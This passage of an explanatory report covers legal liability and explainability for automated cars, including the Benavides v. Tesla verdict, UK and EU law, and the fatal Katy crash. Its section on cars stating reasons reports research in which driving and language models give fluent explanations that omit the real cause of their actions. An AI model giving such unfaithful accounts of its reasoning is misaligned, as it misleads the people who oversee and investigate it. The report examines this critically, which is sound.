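This outcome resembles a moral crumple zone, although Vasquez had more control than that term suggests if she chose to watch a show. The case doesn't establish that a safety driver alone is criminally responsible when a test car kills someone. No jury decided how attentive a safety driver has to be, because Vasquez accepted a plea agreement. Polk gave no reasons for not charging Uber, so it is unclear what evidence would have justified charges. One possible reason is that prosecutors usually have to connect a company's crime to decisions by particular people. Many employees may have contributed to the failings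 that the NTSB found without any one of them committing a crime.

Prosecutors have also charged an ordinary owner. In December 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people in another car. Its driver faced vehicular manslaughter charges in 2022. NHPR describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of a motorist using partial automation.

### Benavides v. Tesla

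The best-known civil case also involved a driver distracted by his phone. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S about 100 miles (160 km) home from his office in Florida with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone while trying to book a flight and bent down to find it. The car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction in Key Largo at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

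McGee had plainly driven badly. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that he had pressed the accelerator to exceed a 45 mph (72 km/h) speed limit and was using Autopilot on a road for which Tesla's instructions ruled it out. He settled separately with Benavides's family for an undisclosed sum. The trial was about whether Tesla was also at fault, and the judge let the jury consider two main defects in the car's design:

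- Drivers could switch Autopilot on where it wasn't designed to work, including roads with stop signs and crossing traffic.
- The car did too little to make sure that drivers paid attention.

The evidence about attention counted against both McGee and Tesla. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot recorded a "strikeout" and switched off, but the driver could restore it by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had received 23 strikeouts in three months, including one on that trip, so he had been warned many times that he wasn't paying enough attention. Tesla had built a system that could detect this habit but still let him keep using it. An expert for the victims argued that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash.

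The victims also argued that the car should have braked for hazards outside its lane. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* notes that Autopilot had detected both the stop sign and the parked car. Tesla's supporters reply that McGee was overriding the system by pressing the accelerator. This raises the question of when a car should overrule its driver.

In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed its own share, and added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others:

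(0.33 × $129 million) + $200 million ≈ $243 million

Tesla could have paid much less by accepting the victims' offer to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025). Fortune also reports that courts had dismissed many similar cases and that Tesla had settled others before trial. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides was the first such case to reach trial in which the victims were outside the car. That probably helped them, because they had never agreed to supervise the car.

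### What the appeal is about

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. On 9 November, the company was still urging that court to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

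Business groups supporting Tesla, including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argue in *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) that the car should not be judged defective for lacking three features the victims wanted: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and braking for hazards outside the lane. They say that none was standard in 2019 and that Florida law judges a product by what was known when the company made it. They also say that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for things that pose no danger and be hit from behind.

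The point about unnecessary braking is reasonable. The argument about industry custom is weaker for the other two features. General Motors had since 2017 been selling Super Cruise, a Level 2 system that worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to watch the driver. One of Florida's two tests for a defect is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and a product already on sale is good evidence that such a design was possible.

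It is harder to show that a different design would have prevented this crash. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee would have had to steer, and he might have left the phone on the floor. But people also reach for phones in ordinary cars. Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, reports the victims' argument that the jury heard enough to conclude that Autopilot's name and marketing had misled McGee. Tesla told viewers in a 2016 advertisement that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".

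The appeals court could also uphold the verdict but reduce the punitive damages. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* describes a brief in which Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asks the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation if it doesn't overturn them. If the compensation is taken as Tesla's $43 million share, the limit would be about $128 million, and Tesla would owe about $170 million in total. The $200 million punitive award is nearly five times Tesla's share but only about one and a half times the victims' total losses, so whether it looks excessive depends on which figure is used.

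### Britain's user-in-charge

American courts work out the driver's responsibility after a crash, while the British Parliament has tried to settle part of it beforehand. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates a legal role called the "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a car and in a position to control it while an officially authorised system is driving. The user-in-charge is not guilty of offences that arise from the way the car drives itself, such as speeding or running a red light.

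The immunity covers only the driving. The Act treats her as the driver for other purposes, so she can still be guilty of being drunk or unlicensed. She also has to pay tolls, and she is responsible for an illegally parked car if she chooses to leave it there. She loses the immunity if she tampers with the car so that the system works where it shouldn't.

Suppose the woman on the motorway is reading when her car signals her to take over before the roadworks. The Act calls this signal a "transition demand" and gives her a transition period to respond. While the car is still driving during that period, she keeps her immunity. Once the period ends, she can be guilty of a driving offence even if she never looked up, unless the offence results from the car breaching certain conditions of its authorisation.

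She may also take the wheel early and crash before she understands the scene, a danger that the takeover experiments suggest. She is then driving and loses her immunity for her own mistakes. But the Act still protects her from the consequences of something the car did earlier, such as entering the closed lane, if she drives as well as a careful and competent driver would "in the circumstances". A court would have to decide whether those circumstances include having been absorbed in a book four seconds before. The law fits the evidence about people fairly well if they do, but otherwise it requires her to do something that many people can't.

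The Act also requires her to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not ended, which she could hardly do without the car's records.

According to Shakespeare Martineau, each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity" that is responsible for how it drives. If the car can travel with nobody in charge, a licensed operator must also oversee it. Naming the responsible organisation in advance should reduce arguments about which of several companies has to act when a fault appears.

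The government is bringing the Act into force in stages, and most of this scheme is not yet available. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. But according to a 2025 UK government consultation paper, the procedure for authorising cars was not yet in force, and the government published draft safety principles for authorisation only in June 2026. It plans to have all the regulations in place in late 2027. Nobody in Britain appears able to claim the immunity yet, because a person can be a user-in-charge only in an authorised car.

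### The robotaxis in London

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in automated taxis in London on 3 September 2026, with a licensed safety driver behind each wheel. Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 was meant to simplify compensation after a crash in an automated car. It makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to prove that anybody was negligent. The insurer can then claim the money back from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer, as Herbert Smith Freehills explains.

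But a car counts as "driving itself" under this law only if nobody is controlling it and nobody needs to monitor it, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency. A safety driver is there to monitor the car. The car must also be on an official list of vehicles that can safely drive themselves. Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) therefore concludes that the insurer's duty may not apply to the London taxis, although this depends on how each car operates and what its safety driver has to do.

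This would make little difference to many victims. If a safety driver carelessly fails to brake for a cyclist, the cyclist can claim for negligence, and the driver's compulsory insurance should cover it. It would matter more when nobody in the car was careless, for example if the software makes the car swerve suddenly and hit the cyclist half a second later, before any driver could react. Under the 2018 Act, the cyclist would only have to show that the car caused the accident. Without the Act, she may have to prove that the software was defective, which could require expert witnesses and data held by the companies she is suing.

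Companies that want to pilot self-driving cars without a safety driver must put them on the official list, according to Mondaq, and the insurer's duty should then apply. A passenger or cyclist may therefore have a simpler claim once the safety driver is gone. Parliament could close the gap sooner by extending that duty to any car whose automated system is engaged, whether or not somebody is watching it.

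### Germany and the European Union

Germany largely avoids this problem because compensation under its Road Traffic Act doesn't depend on who was driving. The keeper of a car, normally the person or company that runs it, is liable for injuries arising from its operation even if the keeper did nothing wrong, except when the accident results from an event such as a natural disaster. The keeper's insurer pays. A cyclist hit by a supervised robotaxi in Berlin wouldn't have to establish whether the car was legally driving itself to be compensated. The law caps this no-fault liability for deaths and injuries at €5 million per accident, and doubles the cap when an automated driving function caused the harm.

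Germany's criminal and traffic law leaves people with more responsibility for the driving than Britain plans to. A 2017 amendment allows someone using conditional automation to look away from the road, but she is still the driver. She has to take over without delay when the car prompts her, or when she should recognise from obvious circumstances that the system can no longer work as intended. The second duty, which covers a burst tyre, for example, is demanding for someone who is allowed to read. A 2021 amendment allowed driverless vehicles in approved areas, provided that a human "technical supervisor" can switch them off remotely and approve their manoeuvres.

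The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, concerns the maker. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A car sold earlier generally stays under the old rules, which date from 1985, even if it crashes in 2030. The new directive changes four things that matter for automated cars:

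- Software counts as a product, so its developer can be liable as a manufacturer.
- A maker can be liable for a defect that it introduces later through an update, or that it leaves in place by failing to supply a necessary safety update.
- A court can order a company to disclose evidence when the injured person has a plausible claim.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or caused the harm, provided that this is likely.

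Victims can still lose if the maker shows that scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. European courts also rarely award punitive damages, so a carmaker is unlikely to face a verdict there that is mostly punitive damages. The directive makes cases like the London cyclist's easier to win within the EU, but it doesn't apply in Great Britain.

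### The United States and its fifty sets of rules

Congress has passed no general law on who pays when an automated car crashes. The National Law Review describes state laws that vary, under which victims bring ordinary claims for negligence or defective products. For a Level 4 taxi, the defendant could be the carmaker, the software developer or the company running the fleet. At Level 3, the person in the driver's seat may share the fault, for example if the car is late in signaling her to take over and she responds slowly.

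The main federal proposal, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would not change this. It would require companies to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that their vehicles are safe, and would override some state restrictions. It would not create new liability rules or shield compliant companies from lawsuits. A subcommittee of the House of Representatives approved it by 12 votes to 11. But in June 2026 the full Energy and Commerce Committee had still not agreed on it, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles*.

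A separate bill on driverless trucks did better, passing the House transport committee by 62 votes to 2 in May. It would give the manufacturer of a Level 4 or 5 truck the duties of a driver, but FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework* reports that the bill expressly leaves liability for crashes to the courts.

According to the National Law Review, California, Nevada and Arizona are among the states that require about $5 million or more of insurance for driverless testing. That would pay for most crashes, but the victims' losses in Benavides were about 26 times that amount. When losses exceed the insurance, a victim depends on the company having enough money to pay the rest.

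### Who gets the traffic ticket

A police officer who sees a driverless car make an illegal U-turn has no driver to ticket. Since 1 July 2026, California has allowed officers to send the manufacturer or operator a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" instead. The notice can cover any traffic violation committed while the automated system is driving, such as blocking a junction or passing a stopped school bus.

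A notice goes into the record that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles considers when it decides on a company's permits. For a large company, this may be a stronger incentive than a fine. Fines of $500 each would cost it $50,000 for 100 violations, while a permit restriction could keep hundreds of taxis off the road. But the incentive works only if officials act on the notices, and a company may reasonably expect them to hesitate to shut down a popular service over minor offences.

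A 2017 Texas law is more direct. It treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator under traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car. In Austin, this suggests that Waymo is the operator when one of its taxis illegally passes a school bus, even if a remote agent gave the car the wrong answer. The law doesn't cover who pays damages if the car injures a child.

The Texas rule may become harder to apply if people buy cars that drive themselves. A buyer owns the car, but the maker might only license the software to her and might keep changing it through updates. If "the owner of the automated driving system" means the buyer, she could get a ticket for a decision the maker's engineers made without her knowledge. The British scheme is clearer because a public register will name the company responsible for each authorised car.

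### Does the law reward staying at Level 2?

At Level 2 the driver usually gets the ticket, faces any criminal charge and bears most of the fault in a civil case. A carmaker whose system takes over the driving also assumes much of this responsibility. The National Law Review says some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 "precisely because of this liability risk", but it names none, and Mercedes gave other reasons for its retreat.

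Liability can discourage a maker from selling a safer car. Suppose a maker's Level 2 cars have 100 serious crashes a year, each causing $5 million of harm. A Level 4 version would halve the crashes, but the maker would have to pay for all 50 that remained.

| | Total harm | Maker pays |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2, drivers pay for everything | $500 million | Nothing |
| Level 2, maker pays 33% | $500 million | $165 million |
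| Level 4, maker pays for everything | $250 million | $250 million |

The Level 4 car is twice as safe, but it costs the maker more in damages even if juries always put a third of the fault on Level 2 makers. A maker that pays a share s of the harm at Level 2 saves on damages by moving to Level 4 only if the Level 4 car has fewer than s times as many crashes. With a 33% share, the Level 4 car would have to prevent more than two-thirds of the Level 2 crashes.

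With punitive damages, Tesla's bill in Benavides came to $243 million, almost 1.9 times the total harm. Tesla would have owed less if it had accepted all of the fault and avoided those damages. But a maker plans for the average crash, and in the invented example, Level 4 would become cheaper only if more than about 27% of Level 2 crashes ended in a verdict like this. If the appeal court limits the punitive damages as Florida asks, the threshold rises to about 38%. Most cases against Tesla have ended in dismissal or settlement, and the settlements are often secret, so outsiders can't work out what an average crash costs the company.

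Benavides therefore weakens the legal reason to stay at Level 2 without removing it. After the verdict, makers have a stronger reason to improve driver assistance than to replace it, because improving it is cheaper than building a fully automated car. A Level 2 maker can restrict its system to suitable roads, install a good camera and lock out drivers who keep ignoring warnings. These measures would address the two main defects the jury considered, and the person would still be the driver.

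The business groups backing Tesla predict that makers will abandon driver assistance for fear of lawsuits and that people will die as a result. In *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, Curley (2026) reports that an association of lawyers who represent injured people argues that liability encourages companies to make safer products. Both groups have an obvious interest in the outcome. The evidence from PARTS suggests that the danger depends on which features makers drop. Losing automatic emergency braking would cost lives, but the jury didn't punish Tesla for offering it. Continuous steering is closer to what the case was about, and its benefit is much less clear.

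Lawmakers can also make Level 2 less appealing before a crash happens. From 7 January 2027, British regulations will restrict the terms companies may use to market automated vehicles, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*. A related offence covers advertising likely to make people think an unauthorised car can drive itself. A maker could still sell a Level 2 car and leave the driver responsible for supervising it, but it would risk prosecution if it told drivers they were there only for legal reasons.

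## Explaining what the car did and why

A court or a settlement can determine who pays for a crash without anyone telling the people harmed why it happened. Uber, for example, settled with Elaine Herzberg's family before a trial could examine the company's decisions. Explanations are also useful for reasons other than deciding who pays, and an explanation that helps one person may be useless to another.

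Suppose an automated car mistakes the shadow of a bridge for an obstacle and brakes hard. A motorcyclist behind runs into the car and breaks her leg. The person in the car needs to know immediately whether there is any danger and whether to do anything. An investigator has months to find out what the sensors detected, how the software responded and whether other cars would do the same. The motorcyclist may want to know why the company sold a car that brakes for shadows, whether the company knew about the problem and what it will change.

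### Who owes the motorcyclist an answer

The usual moral argument for making software understandable is that people who rely on a machine they don't understand don't fully know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds an argument based on the people affected. Responsibility is a relation between those who act and those they act on, so the motorcyclist can reasonably ask why the car did what it did, and a responsible person should be able to answer her, which philosophers call answerability.

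Coeckelbergh gives this duty to the people who develop and use the technology. He assumes that software can't be responsible, because it lacks freedom and awareness. An "object detected" message on the car's display, even if accurate, therefore doesn't count as an answer to the motorcyclist, and is useful only if it helps a person answer her.

This makes the task easier, because people never tell each other every cause of an event. They pick out what the listener needs, so the software only has to be transparent enough for someone to give such an explanation. But that person has to find out what the listener wants to know, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking the people the technology may affect.

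His argument still applies when nobody fully understands the software. An engineer may be unable to say why the program mistook a shadow for an obstacle, but her company can still say how many similar cases it knew about, how it tested the car and why it thought the remaining risk was acceptable. Those are reasons for a decision that people made with far more time than the car had to brake.

### What a car records

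Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves data from the last few seconds before a crash. The long-standing American standard requires five seconds of data on speed, the accelerator and the brakes, recorded twice a second. In 2024 NHTSA decided to require 20 seconds, recorded ten times a second. But in May 2026 it delayed the change and gave carmakers a four-year phase-in, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026).

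A short recording can miss the takeover request. Suppose a Level 3 car gives its driver 10 seconds to respond and she crashes just as the time runs out. A five-second recording begins halfway through that period, so it can't show when the car issued the request. At 130 km/h it covers the last 181 metres, while a 20-second recording would cover 722 metres. UN Regulation 157 partly solves this by requiring a separate record of when the system switches on or off, issues a takeover request or begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

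The car's computers may also hold steering data, camera video and records of the objects the software detected and the path it planned. Outsiders often need the manufacturer's help to obtain or read this data. Techdirt's *Elon Says Teslas Drive Themselves* (2025), which draws on an article by the journalist Fred Lambert, accuses Tesla of trying to hide crash data from the court in the Benavides case.

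Data from even a basic recorder can be used to correct a mistaken account of a crash. After a fatal Tesla crash in Texas in 2021, some people claimed that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB repaired the fire-damaged recorder and found that both front seats were occupied, with the belts buckled, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%. Investigators also ran tests on the road and found that Autopilot's automatic steering would not switch on there.

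### The crash in Katy

At about 8:03 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street in Katy, Texas, where the speed limit was 30 mph (48 km/h). It was daylight, and the road was dry. The street ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right. The car went straight on, crossed a driveway and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76.

The driver of a Tesla that crashed into a Texas home told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. Four days after the crash, Ashok Elluswamy of Tesla gave a different account on X, writing that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator "all the way to 100%" and had kept pressing it even after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

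The NTSB published its first findings on 15 July in *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). They support parts of both accounts.

| Claim | Who made it | What the NTSB's notice says |
|---|---|---|
| The driving software was on | Driver | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) was engaged |
| The driver had passed out | Driver | Nothing |
| He pressed the accelerator to 100% | Tesla | Confirmed from the car's data |
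| The car reached 73 mph (117 km/h) | Tesla | More than 70 mph (113 km/h) |
| He kept pressing after the crash | Tesla | Nothing |

The software can be engaged while the driver overrides it, so the first and third rows don't conflict. The pedal reading doesn't disprove the driver's story either. He may have pressed the pedal when he lost consciousness, mistaken it for the brake, or wanted to go faster. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough". The searches suggest that he found the software too cautious, but they don't show what he was doing at the junction.

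The driver's state of mind matters because prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, according to Covering Katy News' *NTSB Confirms Tesla Driver Overrode Full Self-Driving Before Fatal Katy-Area Crash*. In Texas that offence requires recklessness, which covers deliberately accelerating towards a house but not fainting without warning. If the car accelerated at 4 metres per second squared, it would have taken about 4.5 seconds to go from 30 to 70 mph, so a five-second recording would contain almost nothing from before he pressed the pedal. Medical evidence or video from inside the car might show more about his state of mind.

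Some news reports claimed more than the evidence supports. The Next Web's summary says the NTSB found that the driver caused the crash, but the NTSB has not determined the cause. The headline of Condon (2026), *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother’s living room*, says a human was steering. The NTSB's notice mentions the accelerator but doesn't say who or what was steering. It also doesn't say whether the software tried to turn, warned the driver or could have refused to accelerate towards the end of the road.

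Still, the pedal reading is strong evidence against the simplest version of the driver's story, in which the software accelerated the car by itself. Without it, the public would have had to rely on the conflicting accounts of the driver, who faced prison, and the company, which had a commercial interest in defending its cars.

### The blacked-out crash reports

The public usually learns much less than it did about Katy. Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report certain crashes in which a Level 2 system was engaged within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA publishes these reports, but companies can ask it to remove confidential business information first.

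Tesla accounts for 85% of these reports, or almost 4,000 crashes, according to ClubAlfa's *Guida autonoma, Tesla segnala gli incidenti mortali e poi censura quasi tutto*, citing the news site Electrek. In 99.9% of them, Tesla has withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's operating conditions. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost nothing. Because most of the reports are Tesla's, most of the public record lacks details that would help explain a crash. Tesla's large share doesn't show that its system is more dangerous, because Tesla has many cars with such systems and can detect crashes remotely.

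In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) tried to identify the crashes behind these reports. The published versions still give the city, the type of road, the speed before impact and the time in Coordinated Universal Time. Electrek converted the time to local time and looked for a police report with matching details.

TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two of the matches, both involving cars that had stopped on freeways. On 6 October 2025, a lorry hit a Model 3 standing in a centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida and pushed it into another lorry. At 3 a.m. on 31 October, a pickup hit a Tesla that had stopped on a freeway in Mesa, Arizona. The driver died in both cases. Tesla's report on the Florida crash lists the system as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as zero.

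The software may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a fault in detecting obstacles. Or the driver may have fallen asleep or become ill, and the car may have stopped because he no longer responded. In that case the car would have done what its designers intended, and the fault would lie in a design that stops a car in a live lane. Tesla withheld the description that might show which explanation is right, and the published fields don't even show whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that a Dutch file is also sealed.

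Tesla argues that publication would help its competitors. When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the records, Tesla told the court that rivals could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive. In a letter to NHTSA about other information, Tesla warned that "nefarious actors" could use it to "smear Tesla's brand". Tesla was still asking for secrecy in December 2025, in a *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) covering material on 22 reported incidents.

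A federal judge accepted much of the argument about competition. The ruling lets NHTSA keep software versions and crash descriptions secret, according to Mealey's, *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). But the judge was not convinced that publishing the data on operating conditions would do harm.

A rival could learn something from seeing which versions crash most, but so could a customer deciding whether to buy the car. Other carmakers disclose this information, which suggests that the harm is bearable, although they have fewer crashes to reveal. NHTSA could replace each version number with a random code. Researchers could then see whether crashes cluster in one version without knowing which one, though a determined competitor might work that out from the dates.

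Secrecy makes explanations harder for some people to get than for others. NHTSA can read the full reports, and a court can order a company to disclose more. In July 2026, a Florida judge ruled that a Tesla engineer must disclose all publicly reported incidents in an internal database (Minsky, 2026, *Tesla Told To Disclose Reported Events In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*). But a bereaved family may have to sue to learn why a car stopped on a freeway, which is a poor way for a company to meet the duty Coeckelbergh describes.

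### From what happened to why

Complete records would show that the car braked for the shadow, but might not show why. In Tempe, the NTSB could trace part of the failure through the software because Uber had built it in stages that investigators could check separately, including one that labelled objects and another that predicted their paths. Some newer systems use a single neural network that turns camera pictures into a path. Designers train this network instead of writing rules such as "brake for obstacles". Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's driving resembles the examples or scores well in simulation, and no single number represents a shadow.

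Engineers can still find out what made a difference by changing something in the recording and replaying it. For example, they could replay the bridge scene 100 times, varying the brightness slightly each time.

| Version of the scene | Times the software brakes |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 94 |
| Without the shadow | 6 |
| Without a parked van | 93 |

Removing the shadow lowers the number by 88 and removing the van lowers it by one, so the shadow was almost certainly a cause and the van was not. This test gives much better evidence than an engineer's guess, and nobody can run it on a human driver.

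The test has limits. Engineers need the version of the software that was running at the time, which is one reason withholding it matters. An edited picture may confuse the network simply because it looks odd. If the shadow and a puddle were each enough to trigger the brakes, removing either one would change nothing, so both would look harmless. The test also doesn't show how training made the network so sensitive to shadows. But even without knowing that, engineers may be able to add more bridges to the training examples and check whether the problem goes away.

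### Cars that state their reasons

Replaying a scene takes time and expertise, so researchers have also tried to make driving software give reasons in words. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained one network to drive from video and another to write sentences such as "the car slows down because the light is red". They trained the writing network to focus on the same parts of the picture as the driving network, so that its explanations would draw on the driving network's own workings. They called explanations that only make sense of the driving network's actions afterwards "rationalizations".

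The researchers compared the system's sentences with those of people who had watched the videos. This is a sensible test of whether the explanations sound right, but it can't show whether they are true, because the people had no access to the network either and were guessing from what they saw.

Some recent models write out their reasoning before choosing a path. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that is rewarded during training when its reasoning and path agree, which improved agreement by 37%. A passenger would surely be disturbed if the car announced that it was stopping and then sped up. But the model could earn the same reward by choosing a path for other reasons and writing reasoning to match.

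*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) tested whether a driving model's written reasoning affects its driving. The researchers trained models to reason in words before planning a path. Removing information about the car's own motion and route made the planned paths much worse, but removing the reasoning barely changed their quality, so the paths depended little on the stated reasons.

Ordinary language models can also give fluent explanations that leave out the real cause of their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always "A". The models then tended to choose "A" on new questions and justify it with other reasons. Of 426 explanations that supported such biased answers, only one mentioned the pattern. Those models are old and weren't driving, so the rate may not apply to a car.

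A stated reason can be accurate without causing the action. A speedometer doesn't move the car, but it reliably shows the car's speed. Likewise, the sentence "braking for an obstacle" could be a good report even if the network would have braked without generating it. Someone has to check this by changing the scene and seeing whether the sentence and the braking change together.

### A separate program that explains

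Another approach is to leave the driving software obscure and have a separate program explain it. Yorick Wilks, a computer scientist, proposed this in *A moral companion* and developed the idea with the theologian Marius Dorobantu. They call the program a "moral orthosis", after the medical term for a device, such as a brace, that supports a part of the body rather than replacing it. The program would work alongside the driving software, using a model of rules, causes and outcomes to suggest why the software acted as it did.

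Wilks notes that we don't know how our brains produce speech or sight, and he thinks introspection is a poor guide to our real motives. Courts still explain what people do in terms of motives and desires, and he regards the court system as an orthosis, or external support, that society already uses. He argues that human and machine behaviour are both hard to understand, so both need an outside explainer. For a person, this could be an artificial companion that has learned her habits and preferences through years of conversation.

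There is good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In an experiment that Nisbett and Wilson described in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. This doesn't show that people are usually wrong. A driver who says she braked because a child ran out is probably right, and a bystander would give the same reason.

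The proposal's weakness is that a plausible account may be false. Wilks accepts that the problem is to find the best explanation, and he and Dorobantu note that any behaviour has alternative explanations. They could reply that courts convict people on reconstructed motives, so it would be unfair to demand certainty about a machine. In Katy, a jury may have to infer what a man was thinking from a pedal reading and some phone searches. Those searches resemble a crude version of the companion's records. Another drawback is that few people would confide in a companion if its records might later be used against them in court.

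The comparison with courts is fair up to a point, but it supports a stricter standard for cars. A court hears both sides argue about a driver's motive and can check it against other evidence. Jurors also know from experience how tired or impatient drivers behave, while a network may react to a pattern that no person would notice. A false explanation of a car's behavior can also do more damage. A jury that misjudges a motive wrongs one driver, but if engineers wrongly blame a dirty camera when a car brakes for a shadow, every car with the same software will keep braking for shadows.

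Engineers can also test an explanation of a car's behavior in a way that courts cannot test a person's motive. They could show the explaining program 100 altered scenes and ask it to predict whether the car would brake in each. If the car brakes in half of them, a program that guesses will be right about 50 times. One that is right 95 times has learned something about how the car behaves, even if its account is simplified. Wilks and Dorobantu do not report such a test, so the moral orthosis remains a proposal. An independent body should choose the scenes, because a manufacturer has a reason to prefer explanations that blame the driver.

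### Whether explanations help the driver

An explanation given during an emergency takes up time the person in the car needs in order to act. At a normal speaking rate, a ten-word sentence takes about four seconds, and a car at 130 km/h travels 144 metres in that time.

How a car explains its actions can affect how people drive. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015), in *Why did my car just do that?*, had 64 people use a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself. Some heard what the car was doing ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), and some heard both. Those who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. People preferred to hear only why, and drove better when they did. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, which might lead some owners to switch the messages off.

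The useful message directed drivers' attention to the road instead of telling them something they could already feel, as the other message did. But in this experiment the car was right about the obstacles. If a car mistook a shadow for an obstacle, a confident "Obstacle ahead" could do harm by leading the driver to swerve.

A car can instead tell the driver how unsure it is. While people in a simulator did a visual search task, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2019), in *Automation transparency*, showed them a stylised heartbeat and a number that reflected the system's uncertainty. The display helped them understand the situation before a critical event and take over more safely, but it also significantly increased their workload and interfered with the search task. A Level 3 driver would lose part of the benefit of automation, since she may look away from the road but has to keep an eye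 on the display.

Explanations don't always help. Some drivers in Victor's test-track experiment crashed despite explicit instructions beforehand, and some in Maurer's simulator hesitated after a spoken explanation.

A Level 2 car also can't warn the driver about a stopped lorry it hasn't detected. A screen showing what the car has detected could help her notice that the lorry is missing, but only if she compares the screen with the road, and by then she could have braked.

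When a driver has to take over, the best message is probably a short one that names the hazard and its location, such as "Lane closed, left". The car can give the full explanation once the driver has stopped or the danger has passed. In a Level 4 car, nobody has to act on an explanation, so it doesn't need to be quick, although a passenger may still want one before feeling comfortable being driven.

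## Why people hesitate to be driven by software

Most people say in polls that they would be uneasy in a driverless car. Some of this unease rests on mistakes about risk, which better information might correct. Some of it concerns things that a good crash record would not change, such as drivers losing their jobs or having nobody in the car to ask for help. Surveys often cover both kinds of unease with a single question, so a percentage alone doesn't show how far public reluctance counts against full automation.

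### What people tell pollsters

Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults, "How comfortable would you be riding in a driverless car?" Only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, and 16% said somewhat comfortable. Another 28% answered "not too comfortable", and 43% answered "not at all".

The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring club, surveyed 888 drivers in January 2025. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13% would trust a self-driving vehicle, while six in ten were afraid to ride in one. The drivers were much more interested in technology that supports a human driver. Some 78% thought carmakers should prioritize better safety systems, compared with 13% for self-driving, and 64% wanted automatic emergency braking in their next car.

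The share of people afraid to be driven by software has risen and fallen over the years. It was 71% in early 2019, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA Survey*, and AAA attributed the fear to several widely reported crashes. Automotive Fleet gives 55% for 2022 and 68% a year later. People's opinions are probably not very settled, given how much the figure changed in that year.

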